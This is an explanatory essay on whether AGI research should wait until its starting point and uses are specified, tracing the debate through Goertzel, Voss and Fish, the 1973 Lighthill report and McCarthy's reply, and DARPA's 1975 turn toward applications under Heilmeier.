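# Should AGI research wait until its starting point and its uses are specified?

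## What it means to specify a starting point and a use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have wanted to build one since the first electronic computers, and for nearly as long other people have asked them what they would build first and what it would be used for. Some of these critics think the work is premature until its advocates can answer. The advocates reply that researchers have to pursue a general design (an architecture or learning method that works across many tasks) for its own sake, because nobody can list its uses beforehand and its parts show little until they work together. Since 1973 the dispute has appeared in a British review of AI research, American defence budgets, the plans of several companies and, recently, European law.

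### General and narrow AI

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, gave that name to a body of work that, they wrote, had never had one. They meant, loosely, systems with some understanding and control of themselves that can solve varied and complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that are new to them. They contrasted these with narrow AI, such as a program for playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving a car. A narrow system serves one task or domain, and engineers must rework it before it can do another. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, give two IBM machines as examples. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but nobody could apply its skill to a different problem without substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the television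 quiz *Jeopardy* in 2011, but before it could do insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues liken this to operating on a person's brain before each new sort of task.

*What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that combining enough narrow programs does not produce general intelligence, or at least not yet. It describes a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow algorithms of the day and is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. The post acknowledges that individual people have much the same profile. But the kludge would not necessarily be able to apply what it had learned in one domain to another, and that ability is a large part of what people mean by "general".

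Early AI did not need the word "general" in its name, because its founders already wanted thinking machines. One famous program of the period was called the General Problem Solver. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, describes how the mainstream of the field turned to special-purpose work in the 1970s and 1980s after the ambitious projects fell short. To many of those who still wanted thinking machines, AGI was just AI with a "G" added. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a slight on everyone else, and points out in the same article that narrow goals such as game playing later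 helped advance machine intelligence. The people who quarrelled in the 1970s therefore wrote about artificial intelligence or thinking machines rather than "AGI", but they had the same ambition. In 1970, for example, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

Definitions of AGI still vary, so whether a project has reached its goal can depend on the definition used. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines AGI as any AI system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, but notes that people often use the term for a system that can do every task a human can. The chatbots of 2026 meet the weaker definition fairly easily, but it is still disputed whether any system meets the stronger one.

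### Two demands

A starting point is the first, simpler system from which a project expects to reach general intelligence by extension. Turing (1950) ended his paper on machine intelligence by hoping that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields and asking, "But which are the best ones to start with?" One candidate was an abstract activity such as chess. Another was to give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both. He also proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. On that view, research finds its starting point along the way, so having one cannot be a condition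 for beginning.

Any project can name a first system, but that system is a starting point only if the project can give some reason to think that extending it will produce the rest of general intelligence. That reason may turn out to be wrong. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture which meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the others.

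A use case is a named task that a system is meant to do for named users, and against which people can judge it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2024) shows how much detail this involves. Contributors had to fill in a form about each system, including its objectives, stakeholders, data, performance indicators and vulnerabilities. They submitted 187 cases, and the compilers kept 81 that were already in operation, including a system that detects fraudulent medical claims and one that matches children to daycare centres.

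A project can meet either demand without the other. Suppose that a laboratory sets out to build a general learning machine. Its director announces that the first version will learn to find hidden objects in a simulated house, that the next will add speech, and that every later version will keep the same learning method. The laboratory now has a starting point, and outsiders can argue about whether it is a good one. But nobody needs objects found in a simulated house, and the director has no idea who will use the finished machine. Now give the laboratory a different director, who signs an agreement with a hospital. The finished machine will draw up the timetable for the operating theatres, the theatre managers will use it, and the hospital will judge it by the hours that the theatres stand idle. Here is a use, complete with users and a measure, from a director who cannot say what the laboratory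 will build in its first year. (The hospital might also buy an ordinary scheduling program, which would serve the use perfectly well and lead nowhere near general intelligence.)

The first director has a real counterpart. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described a prototype that the company Adaptive A.I. was building. Its three test domains, all in simple two-dimensional virtual worlds, were watching over a secure site, identifying at least a hundred objects by voice command, and exploring a maze. Voss granted that other programs had done such things many times before. The prototype was meant to be new because one system would do all three without programming specific to any of them. The company put work on commercial performance on a separate track.

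### The case for waiting

Greg Fish set out most of the materials for this case in February 2012, in World of Weird Things' *why do we want to build a fully fledged a.g.i.?*, a blog essay that approaches the subject as a software architect would, asking why anyone wants the thing before asking how to make it. Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. Before designing anything, designers should settle why anyone would want it.
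2. A good reason is a benefit that somebody can weigh against the cost.
3. Nobody has named such a benefit for AGI.
4. Nobody has a test that would distinguish an AGI from one more large expert system (a program that applies knowledge taken from human specialists), so its backers could not tell whether they had got what they paid for.
5. Nobody knows where to start, or even whether the machine would need a body.
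6. To build a sapient machine on purpose is to experiment on it, and the builders owe a justification for that.
7. Therefore work on AGI should wait until its advocates can say what they would build first and what it would be for.

Fish does not assert the last line, and ends the essay by inviting readers to point out any missed benefits. The essay considers several possible benefits and finds each doubtful. An AGI might be a friend or partner, but nobody knows whether it would want to be. It might teach us how people think, but what works in an artificial neural network need not hold for a brain. It might show how intellect emerges, though it would be only one example, and a controversial one. The owners of expert systems, by contrast, can count the lives saved or the efficiency gained.

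New knowledge would affect some of the premises more than others. The claim that nobody has named a benefit, a test or a place to start describes the state of knowledge in 2012, and one good answer would make it outdated. The architect's rule is a principle, and people can dispute whether it applies to research at all, since an architect normally has a client and a scientist often doesn't. The worry about experimenting on a sapient being would remain even if someone specified very precisely what the being was for.

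### The case for going ahead

Voss gives the fullest statement of the opposing view, and Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on the foundations of AGI, supply a step that Voss leaves out. In the same form:

1. General intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, and not any particular stock of them.
2. Nobody can therefore list in advance what a generally intelligent machine will do.
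3. Special-purpose systems, bundled together, do not add up to a general one, so designers have to begin from a plan of the whole.
4. The parts of such a whole show little until they work together.
5. A project that must prove itself on some application along the way will spend its effort on the application.
6. Therefore researchers should work on a general design directly, and now, and let the uses follow.

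Voss adds an economic argument. Engineers who build for one domain at a time solve the same problems repeatedly, whereas a general learner would let them solve each problem once. But Voss acknowledges that generality reduces efficiency, and that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients. So an early general system will probably lose to a specialised rival at any given task. This is one reason advocates distrust the demand to specify a use. Another is that commercial considerations can, in Voss's word, "hijack" a project.

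The fullest version of the claim that the parts show little on their own came from work around the AGI roadmap of 2009 and the OpenCog project. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had made a different argument in his reply to the Lighthill report of 1973, where he defended AI as a science with its own problems. This is an argument for basic research, which funders support for the sake of knowledge or method, without a buyer in mind. Wang lists "too early" among eight objections that AGI researchers commonly hear, along with the complaints that AI already covers the subject and that AGI is all hype.

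The critic says that nobody can name what AGI is for, and the advocate nearly agrees, but they disagree about whether this counts against the project. Even if nobody can list all of a machine's uses, somebody might be able to name a first one, so the advocate must also argue that serving that use would do harm. The critic must explain why a rule requiring measurable benefits would not also shut down a great deal of ordinary science. Advocates also do not fully agree on whether narrow work leads to general intelligence. Wang and Goertzel report that most AGI researchers think bundling narrow systems together is hopeless, while Voss expects conventional research to reach general intelligence eventually, though slowly and inefficiently.

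### Why critics ask, and what they would stop

People make the same demand for different reasons. The most familiar is that whoever spends taxpayers' or investors' money has to account for what it bought. A use case makes this easy. An intermediate result, meaning something useful or measurable that a project can show before it is finished, sometimes does too.

Even if funding were unlimited, engineers would need requirements to choose between designs. Fish raises one such choice, whether an AGI needs a body. It is not obvious that engineers must know the AGI's use to answer this. Voss derives a list of requirements from the idea of general intelligence itself. They include senses, a coherent store for what the system learns, and adaptive means of acting. Voss argues from the example of Helen Keller that the senses can be very limited.

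Adams and colleagues, who advocate AGI, insist that researchers specify the agent, its tasks and its environment well, since otherwise they may produce a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat or compare with anything. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that tests for a finished AGI may be fairly straightforward, such as whether a robot can graduate from a university, but that measures of partial progress remain "controversial and problematic". A precise test can also mislead. MIRI's post quotes Allen Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The chess machines that later beat every human player could do nothing else.

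Safety is the remaining reason. Testers can check a system against its task, users and operating conditions only if the system is well-scoped, meaning that its makers have fixed these in advance.

Answering one of these concerns may leave the others unresolved. A founder who pays for everything with private wealth doesn't have to account to taxpayers, but the neighbours may still worry about what is in the building. Scientists can test a machine by its score on a set of video games, but that score isn't a product an investor can sell. The investor would be happier with a machine that draws up hospital timetables, though scientists would learn very little from those timetables about whether the machine was general.

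Critics also differ in how much they would stop. Some ask only that a particular funder not support the research, and a project that one ministry turns down can still seek money elsewhere. Others say no one should build AGI, including people who spend their own money. Others object only to deployment and would let researchers build and study what they like, provided they keep it from the public until they can say what it is for.

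Which of these a critic can justify depends on the critic's reason. Concern for public money supports refusing to fund the research and little else. Fish worries about experimenting on a sapient machine, which would happen in the laboratory, so a ban on deployment would come too late. A ban on deployment may be enough for a critic who fears accidents among users, but not for one who thinks the machine could do damage before its release.

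The strength of the demand also affects which specification is worth asking for. A funder deciding whether to begin may want to know about both the first system and the eventual use. A general-purpose model is a trained model that a company offers for many tasks it has not listed. When the company wants to release one, the first system already exists, so a regulator who asks for a specification is asking about the use.

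## The Lighthill report of 1973 and John McCarthy's reply

By 1971 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for artificial intelligence research but had no general view of the field. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for one to help the Council decide what to support. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, known for his work in fluid dynamics, and had never worked on AI. He described his survey as the view of a layperson who had spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers. He finished it in July 1972, and the Council published it in 1973 with four replies. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole exchange.

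The main British groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, notes that the Council was worried about the cost, and about research that had not delivered what its advocates promised. Howe (2007), who was running one of the Edinburgh groups at the time, gives another reason for the report in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. The senior researchers at Edinburgh were quarrelling, partly over what AI research was for, and the Council called in Lighthill when it learned of this.

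### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people with machines at particular jobs, such as reading handwriting, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. He thought it should be judged like any other automation, by whether it does better than conventional engineering. This was a hard test because a British firm had already built an automatic landing system with ordinary control technology, and had convinced the air safety authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million times.

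Category C is the study of the central nervous system using computers. For example, researchers build a model of visual memory and compare its behaviour with what psychologists and neurobiologists observe.

B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics some human abilities without doing a useful job in a person's place, so a chess program counted as one. The builders hoped to learn general lessons about automatic devices, which would help the engineers in A, and about human abilities, which would help the scientists in C.

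Lighthill used this map to argue that A and C each have a clear aim and a natural place in an older discipline. B has neither, so it must be justified mainly by what it contributes to the other two. He judged that it had contributed little and that its own results were the most disappointing of all. He concluded that the case for B fails, and that without B nothing holds A and C together as one field. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but he forecast that over the next 25 years automation would draw closer to engineering, and brain research closer to psychology and neurobiology, while B would lose first its prestige and then its funding. This forecast came close to a recommendation because its readers were the people who decided the funding.

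### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill attributed the disappointments to what he called the combinatorial explosion. Many programs of the period solved problems by searching through sequences of steps. With *n* alternatives at each step, there are *n*ʳ different sequences of *r* steps, and this number grows very fast as *r* increases.

Suppose a program has 10 alternatives at each step and can check a million sequences a second. It can check every six-step sequence in one second, but twelve steps would take eleven and a half days, and fifteen steps about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three more steps in the same time. If the program knew about more things and so had 20 alternatives at each step, the twelve-step search would take about 130 years on the original computer. Lighthill expected general programs to have the most trouble with this growth, because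 they have to know about many things.

Researchers used heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look, to deal with this. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who wrote one of the four replies, gave the example of looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked "SRC". This sometimes fails, but it avoids a search of the whole office. If a heuristic lets the program above discard seven of its ten alternatives at every step, the twelve-step search takes about half a second.

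Lighthill did not think heuristics could make general programs work. People supplied the heuristics from their own experience of one subject, and he thought the program's intelligence came from that experience. The best example was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass spectrometer readings. It worked because its builders had studied that one problem extremely carefully. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed. After 25 years of effort, chess programs played like good club amateurs, and Lighthill credited even this to the people who had supplied the rules for evaluating a position.

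Some researchers thought they had recently found a starting point. Terry Winograd, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written a program that obeyed commands and answered questions in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired the work so much that he added a postscript about it, but he did not believe anyone could extend it very far. In his view, a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop, and a wider subject would run into the combinatorial explosion.

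### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, then at Stanford, thought Lighthill's three categories of AI research left out AI itself. His 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* describes the missing subject as the study of how information and problem solving are structured, whatever the application and whether or not any animal or person solves problems that way. McCarthy wrote that an AI researcher who took the categories seriously would immediately lose intellectual contact with Lighthill.

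McCarthy then had to show that there was something to study. He first argued that thinking takes place in a world with a certain structure, where objects exist and move about, actions have effects that are only partly known, and anyone with a goal has limited information. People, animals and machines face largely the same situation.

McCarthy thought it plausible that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Playing chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Any solver also has to pick out the relevant part of what it knows and divide a large problem into smaller ones it can think about separately. If this is right, a scientist can study look-ahead without studying brains or having a product to sell.

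McCarthy then argued that such questions need experiments, and he used Lighthill's own example of chess against him. Lighthill had said that a chess program's skill lay in its rules for evaluating positions. The first people to write chess programs had assumed the same, but when they ran the programs, they found that the choice of which moves to examine mattered even more. A program usually lost because it had never examined the right line of play, and only rarely because it had misjudged the position at the end of one. This finding bears directly on the combinatorial explosion because it concerns how to search when there are too many possibilities to examine them all.

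Finally, McCarthy held that researchers should choose a problem for what it tests. Chess is good for studying search, even though nobody needs a machine to play it. He borrowed a comparison from a Soviet computer scientist, who had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is small and multiplies quickly. In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for a debate with Lighthill that the BBC filmed at the Royal Institution that June, McCarthy asked whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants.

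McCarthy also answered some of Lighthill's specific disappointments. Conventional engineers could land an aeroplane because they had radio beacons and a straight, empty runway. To land on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it, a machine would need the techniques that AI researchers were working on. McCarthy added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and called their ways of reducing it heuristics.

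McCarthy conceded that AI had contributed little to neurophysiology and that most of its practical by-products might have appeared without it. He also conceded that much of the research had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do a new thing and publishes the fact without explaining which mechanism made it possible or what anyone has learned. He was tired of inventors who every so often decided that a single formalism, such as the General Problem Solver, could handle any problem given the right knowledge. Some had published predictions based on this belief that then failed. McCarthy thought that one of these formalisms would most likely prove adequate in the end, and asked only that their inventors express their hopes more cautiously.

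McCarthy had made a prediction of his own, betting £250 that chess programs would be better than amateurs by 1978. He lost that year when the chess master David Levy, who had taken the other side of the bet, beat the strongest program of the day. McCarthy had written beforehand that he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised if he lost. He had also written that he could not name a date by which failure at chess should count against AI as a whole, which was honest but left funders with no way of knowing when to stop.

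### Does a distinct subject deserve money?

In his notes for the debate, McCarthy thought that refuting Lighthill required showing that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments to answer them are worthwhile. He added that some evidence of success would also help. His review does well on the first point, and the chess finding is a fair example of the third. The second point bears on funding, but McCarthy mostly takes it for granted. Showing that a subject is distinct does not oblige a research council to fund it. Chess openings, for example, have a theory of their own, which is the same for any player.

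McCarthy's notes contain one argument for the value of the work, which is that abandoning AI would mean deciding that intellectual mechanisms are impossible to understand or not worth understanding. That would be a strange decision for a scientific body, but a council with a fixed budget can stop funding AI without making it. The council may think the mechanisms are worth understanding and still prefer to spend the money on astronomy.

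The other contributors to the symposium addressed the funder's problem more directly. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, with the aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He argued that a council should care about this research because it had produced programming languages and ideas that both engineers and psychologists now used. Engineers in category A could not have produced them, because they were under pressure to find the cheapest working solution, which might be intellectually rather dull. Without support for basic research, there would also be nowhere to train people for the other two categories. Sutherland also defended work with actual robots, because researchers had not realised how messy real images are until they connected their programs to cameras. Before then, people had been tidying up the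 input without noticing.

Needham, who broadly agreed with Lighthill, pointed out that several of the by-products Sutherland credited to AI were older ideas. He had met some of them himself in library automation and machine translation in the 1950s. He concluded that by-products could not justify category B. He was more cautious on the main question, whether there are general principles of heuristic search to find. He noted that researchers had already proved at least one theorem of this kind, but he doubted that there was much more to find. If Needham was right, McCarthy's subject was real but small. In 1973, only more research could have settled the matter.

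Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels. Nobody would call the building of wind tunnels the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds. The bridge is aerodynamics, and the tunnel is a piece of equipment for testing it. AI did not yet have its aerodynamics, and Michie thought that researchers should choose their own test problems until it did. He offered the Council something to judge them by in the meantime, namely whether they advanced the art of programming. (Michie also complained about the three categories, which was a little awkward. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Michie had drawn the field for the SRC several years earlier as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.)

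Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague and by this time his opponent, came nearest to demanding a specification. He wanted anyone proposing a technological project to say exactly what it was meant to achieve, what it would cost and how likely it was to succeed, and anyone proposing a scientific project to say which sciences it would enrich. His own answer was the sciences of human thought and perception, which he suggested calling "cognitive science". He was mostly on Lighthill's side, though less firmly than Bushell suggests. He had some sympathy for Sutherland's basic research, because the same general problems kept turning up in different parts of the study of the mind.

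These questions are fair to both sides, since a scientist can answer the second one without naming a product. Lighthill's own test was less fair. He approved of research in category C as the pursuit of knowledge "for its own sake", but valued category B mainly for what it contributed to something else. Sutherland noticed that Lighthill never said why the theory of intelligent mechanisms could not be worth having in its own right. Lighthill might have replied that biologists already knew what they were studying and AI researchers did not, but that would have been a different complaint, about the subject's immaturity.

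Lighthill also concluded too much from the combinatorial explosion. It shows that no computer will get far by trying everything, but not that every useful heuristic must come from a person and fit only one subject. Sutherland admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a program develop its own heuristics, but he thought Lighthill's confidence about the limits of the method was almost an act of faith. Still, Lighthill's forecast was rather accurate. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect, before 2000, a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge, and nobody built one by then. He refused to base any decision on what might happen after that. The chatbots of the 2020s, which learned from enormous quantities of text, fall outside his forecast, but they are evidence against the idea that programmers must supply knowledge one subject at a time.

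So McCarthy removed Lighthill's reason for ruling out the general study of intelligence on principle. That study could then compete for money with other basic research, but McCarthy's own complaints about the field would have counted against it, because a science that cannot tell a discovery from a stunt is a poor investment even if its questions are good. Sutherland made the better case for money, and he asked for less than one might expect. He thought it would be a mistake to spend a large sum, such as a million pounds, immediately, because Britain had so little first-class basic research in AI. He wanted the Council to send young researchers to America, buy a compatible computer, and give generous support for five to seven years to any individual who was clearly good enough. Michie disputed the low opinion of British work.

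### What happened to British AI

The Council did not follow Sutherland's advice. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the Council itself that lasted almost a decade. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research quickly disappeared. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that the Edinburgh department had only four academic staff by 1979.

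Lighthill was only partly responsible for this. The quarrels at Edinburgh continued after his survey, and in 1974 the university reorganised the whole subject on the advice of its own committee. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex, and Michie got a separate unit. According to Howe, two more leading researchers moved to the university's computer science department in 1979, so the figure of four is partly the result of people changing departments. Lighthill, who was hardly a neutral witness, claimed in a 1982 letter quoted by Agar that his survey had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

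The research that survived gives some support to each side. In the 1970s the Edinburgh group developed a widely used version of Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws the conclusions. Prolog grew out of work on general methods of logical inference, the sort of research McCarthy wanted to protect, although Lighthill could have counted it as automation, since he had put theorem proving in that category. It strongly influenced the Fifth Generation project, a large computing programme that the Japanese government ran in the 1980s. The British government responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which funded AI again, and the Edinburgh department grew from four academic staff to fifteen. Nobody applying for funding in 1973 could have predicted these results. On the other hand, Howe attributes the return of confidence to practical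 successes, especially expert systems, and the new money went to collaborations between universities and companies. Lighthill had recommended that research be tied to applications in much the same way.

Historians have also challenged the view that Lighthill was an impartial outsider. Drawing on Lighthill's papers, Agar argues that he believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He once held back a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months while he rewrote it so that engine designers could follow it. Agar also shows that the Council gave Lighthill early guidance about the direction of the survey. Lighthill's motives don't invalidate his argument, and his evidence about the programs of 1972 was mostly sound. But if Agar is right, Lighthill began the survey already holding the premise his argument most depended on, that category B research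 must be justified by its contribution to the other two categories.

The report's effect outside Britain is even more doubtful. Bundy (2019), who was a young researcher at Edinburgh at the time, gives the usual account in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, which is that the survey led to drastic cuts across the world, the first "AI winter". In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Haigh points out elsewhere that membership of SIGART, the AI group of the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. These figures don't measure funding, and we can infer little about Britain from them, so Haigh and Bundy may both be right about the places they know best. American researchers did take notice of the report, and eleven signed a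 letter to Flowers in May 1973. But their money came largely from the American defence research agency, which was beginning to ask for practical applications for its own reasons.

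## The US defence research agency asks for applications, 1975 to 1993

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense, had paid for most American AI research since the early 1960s. Its computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), gave most of the money to laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), and for about a decade it largely let them choose their own problems. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had founded the office in 1962 and was running it again by 1975, was sure that good research on computers would lead to military uses.

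In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), it limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) reports that Congress soon repealed the amendment but that the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. (The agency hired Roland and Shiman, who are historians, to write part of its history, then stopped paying them before they had finished.) In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name, which made it DARPA.

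By early 1975 the pressure for applications was affecting the wording of research proposals. Licklider had asked John McCarthy whether he could remove all mention of chess from one of them. In his reply, preserved in the files of the Stanford AI Lab (1975), McCarthy repeated the fruit-fly argument he had used against Lighthill, admitted that most people wrote chess programs for sport and learned little from them, and offered an analogy between his chess problem and one in military intelligence. He also promised an introduction that a non-scientist could follow almost entirely.

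### The Easter Message

George Heilmeier became DARPA's director around the start of 1975. He was an electrical engineer who had worked on early liquid crystal displays and then spent several years at the Pentagon. On Easter Sunday, Licklider began a long message about him to the heads of several IPTO-funded laboratories, which he sent the following Wednesday, 2 April.

Licklider wrote that DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research in a little over ten years, and that a new director would naturally ask what national defence had got for it. Most people who heard this question answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". Planning notes from the same spring give a lower figure, more than $35 million, and include a guess that DARPA supplied about three-quarters of all AI funding. If the guess was right, researchers whom Heilmeier turned down had few other sources of money.

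According to Licklider, Heilmeier wanted six things from IPTO. He wanted computers to read Morse code through noise and other signals, pick out key words in a stream of speech, and understand speech more fully if the military had a clear use for that. He also wanted IPTO to solve the department's "software problem", contribute to command and control (the systems through which commanders direct their forces), and help another DARPA office with sonar.

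Licklider regretted that this list left out some of the main items on his own. He wanted, among other things, a system to guide poorly trained mechanics through repairs, automatic interpretation of photographs, and ordinary spoken conversation with computers. These are also uses, and some have obvious users. Licklider and Heilmeier disagreed about whether a customer had to exist already. Licklider took it as an axiom that computers that understood language would matter enormously to the armed forces. According to Licklider, Heilmeier's basic question was who in the department needed a thing and was "willing to put up some money on it now".

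Licklider thought this question favoured small improvements. He put his hopes in new methods and advanced systems built from them, and feared that research tied to particular military problems would produce only many minor advances. For example, both men wanted to make software cheaper and more reliable, but Licklider thought the main hope of a fundamental solution was automatic programming, in which computers write the programs. That was a long way off, and he complained that people in power opposed anything that would not be ready while they were still in their jobs.

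Like Sutherland in Britain, Licklider also defended basic research by pointing to its by-products. IPTO credited AI research with a big part of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and with the pushdown list, a way of storing data that nearly all programmers had come to use. According to the planning notes, time-sharing had created an industry of 200 companies. People who work on very hard problems have to invent tools, and the tools are useful even if the problems are never solved.

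LISP, the programming language McCarthy developed for AI, is perhaps the best example. As the National Research Council explains, AI researchers needed to manipulate logical formulas, which earlier languages handled awkwardly. To make LISP run well, they also needed automatic memory management, which reclaims storage that a program has finished with. LISP influenced many later languages, including Java.

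The mechanism is plausible, but it should work for any hard problem in computing. A funder who wanted more such tools might have got them by funding research on weather forecasting. The tools are also not evidence that anyone can build an intelligent machine, since time-sharing would be just as useful if nobody ever built one.

Licklider could also point to DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill had praised, MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, and MACSYMA, which did algebra and calculus. All three performed about as well as human experts or better, but each worked in a single subject. They impressed the administrators no more than time-sharing did because, Licklider wrote, the administrators were really asking "where are the intelligent weapon systems?"

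After meeting Heilmeier on the Monday, Licklider described the new policy more exactly. DARPA would end its open-ended funding of AI and redirect most of the research to testing what the field could already do for defence. It would ask other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, to pay for more of the basic research. The AI budget would stay the same for the time being, but it now had to cover applications as well.

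By Wednesday Licklider was proposing to meet Heilmeier more than halfway. He wanted IPTO to build up an engineering wing that would give university researchers customers and real tests of their ideas. He conceded that basic science could not get along "playing so much to itself". He still wanted major advances, not incremental work, and he hoped that successful applications would eventually bring in more money for both basic science and engineering.

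### Heilmeier's side

In an interview more than thirty years later, Heilmeier (2007) recalled AI researchers who expected money without sending him interesting proposals or reports he could use to judge their progress. One university visitor told him that his job was to get them the money and that he shouldn't ask questions. Heilmeier thought some of the research was fine and admitted that he did not understand all of it, but he wanted to know what the technology could do "now, not 20 years from now".

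So Heilmeier set the researchers some problems. One group worked on recognising who was tapping a Morse key as well as what the message said. Another worked on sonar. Some Navy people could recognise a submarine from wiggly lines on a paper recording, and he wanted a computer to do the same. He judged both groups "reasonably successful". In return, he said, DARPA kept funding basic research.

These were sensible problems to choose because people could already do both tasks, which gave testers something to compare the computer with. Sonar also suited Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, one of the scientists behind DENDRAL, who had a sonar project that IPTO was joining. But a program that reads sonar recordings is a narrow system, so its success is weak evidence of whether general research was worth continuing.

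The budget suggests the bargain was less even than Heilmeier remembered. Roland and Shiman report that basic research fell from about 60 per cent of IPTO's funding at the start of the 1970s to 42 per cent in 1980, and that IPTO's total funding stagnated while Heilmeier was director. They also say he drove Licklider out of the agency, though Licklider had already told colleagues he was thinking of returning to MIT that September.

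Speech research suffered most visibly. In 1971 IPTO had committed $3 million a year for five years, and its advisers set a target of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. A CMU system called HARPY came closest and may have exceeded the target. But nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand, and some of DARPA's managers decided that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without the planned second phase. Yet the National Research Council traces Dragon Systems' leading dictation software of the late 1990s directly to the programme's work at CMU. Dragon released its first continuous dictation product in 1997, so the useful result took just over twenty years.

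### The Catechism and a proposal for AGI

Heilmeier read every funding order before he signed it and asked the same questions about each. They became known as the Heilmeier Catechism, and some DARPA office directors later printed them on the backs of their business cards. In the version that Heilmeier gave in 2007, they amount to this:

1. What are you trying to do, in plain words?
2. How do people do it today, and what limits them?
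3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. If it succeeds completely, what difference will it make to national security?
5. What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
6. How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the midterm and final exams?

Suppose the director of the imaginary laboratory described earlier applies to Heilmeier for money. The laboratory's machine will first learn to find hidden objects in a simulated house. The director can easily answer the first two questions. The laboratory wants to build one machine that can learn whatever a person can learn, and at present engineers have to build a separate program for each task.

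The third question is harder. The director can say that one learning method will work for every task, but to meet the demand for a starting point, the director must also give a reason to expect that a method that finds objects will later handle speech. If the only reason is that the method works in the house, Heilmeier should probably turn the director away.

The fourth question is almost too easy to answer, because the director can assume complete success. A machine that could learn any job would make a difference to almost every office in the Pentagon. The main technical risk is that the method works only in the house, and the laboratory can reduce that risk by trying the method on a very different task early.

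A rising score at finding objects would be a poor midterm exam, since programmers could raise it with tricks that work only in houses. In a better midterm, an outsider would choose a new task after two years, such as sorting photographs of vehicles, and the laboratory would pass if the machine learned it within a week without anyone writing code for it. For the final exam, the machine might learn several ordinary jobs from the instructions given to new employees. The director can honestly give a cost and a date for the midterm but can only guess at them for the final, and Heilmeier could reasonably agree to pay for the work up to the midterm.

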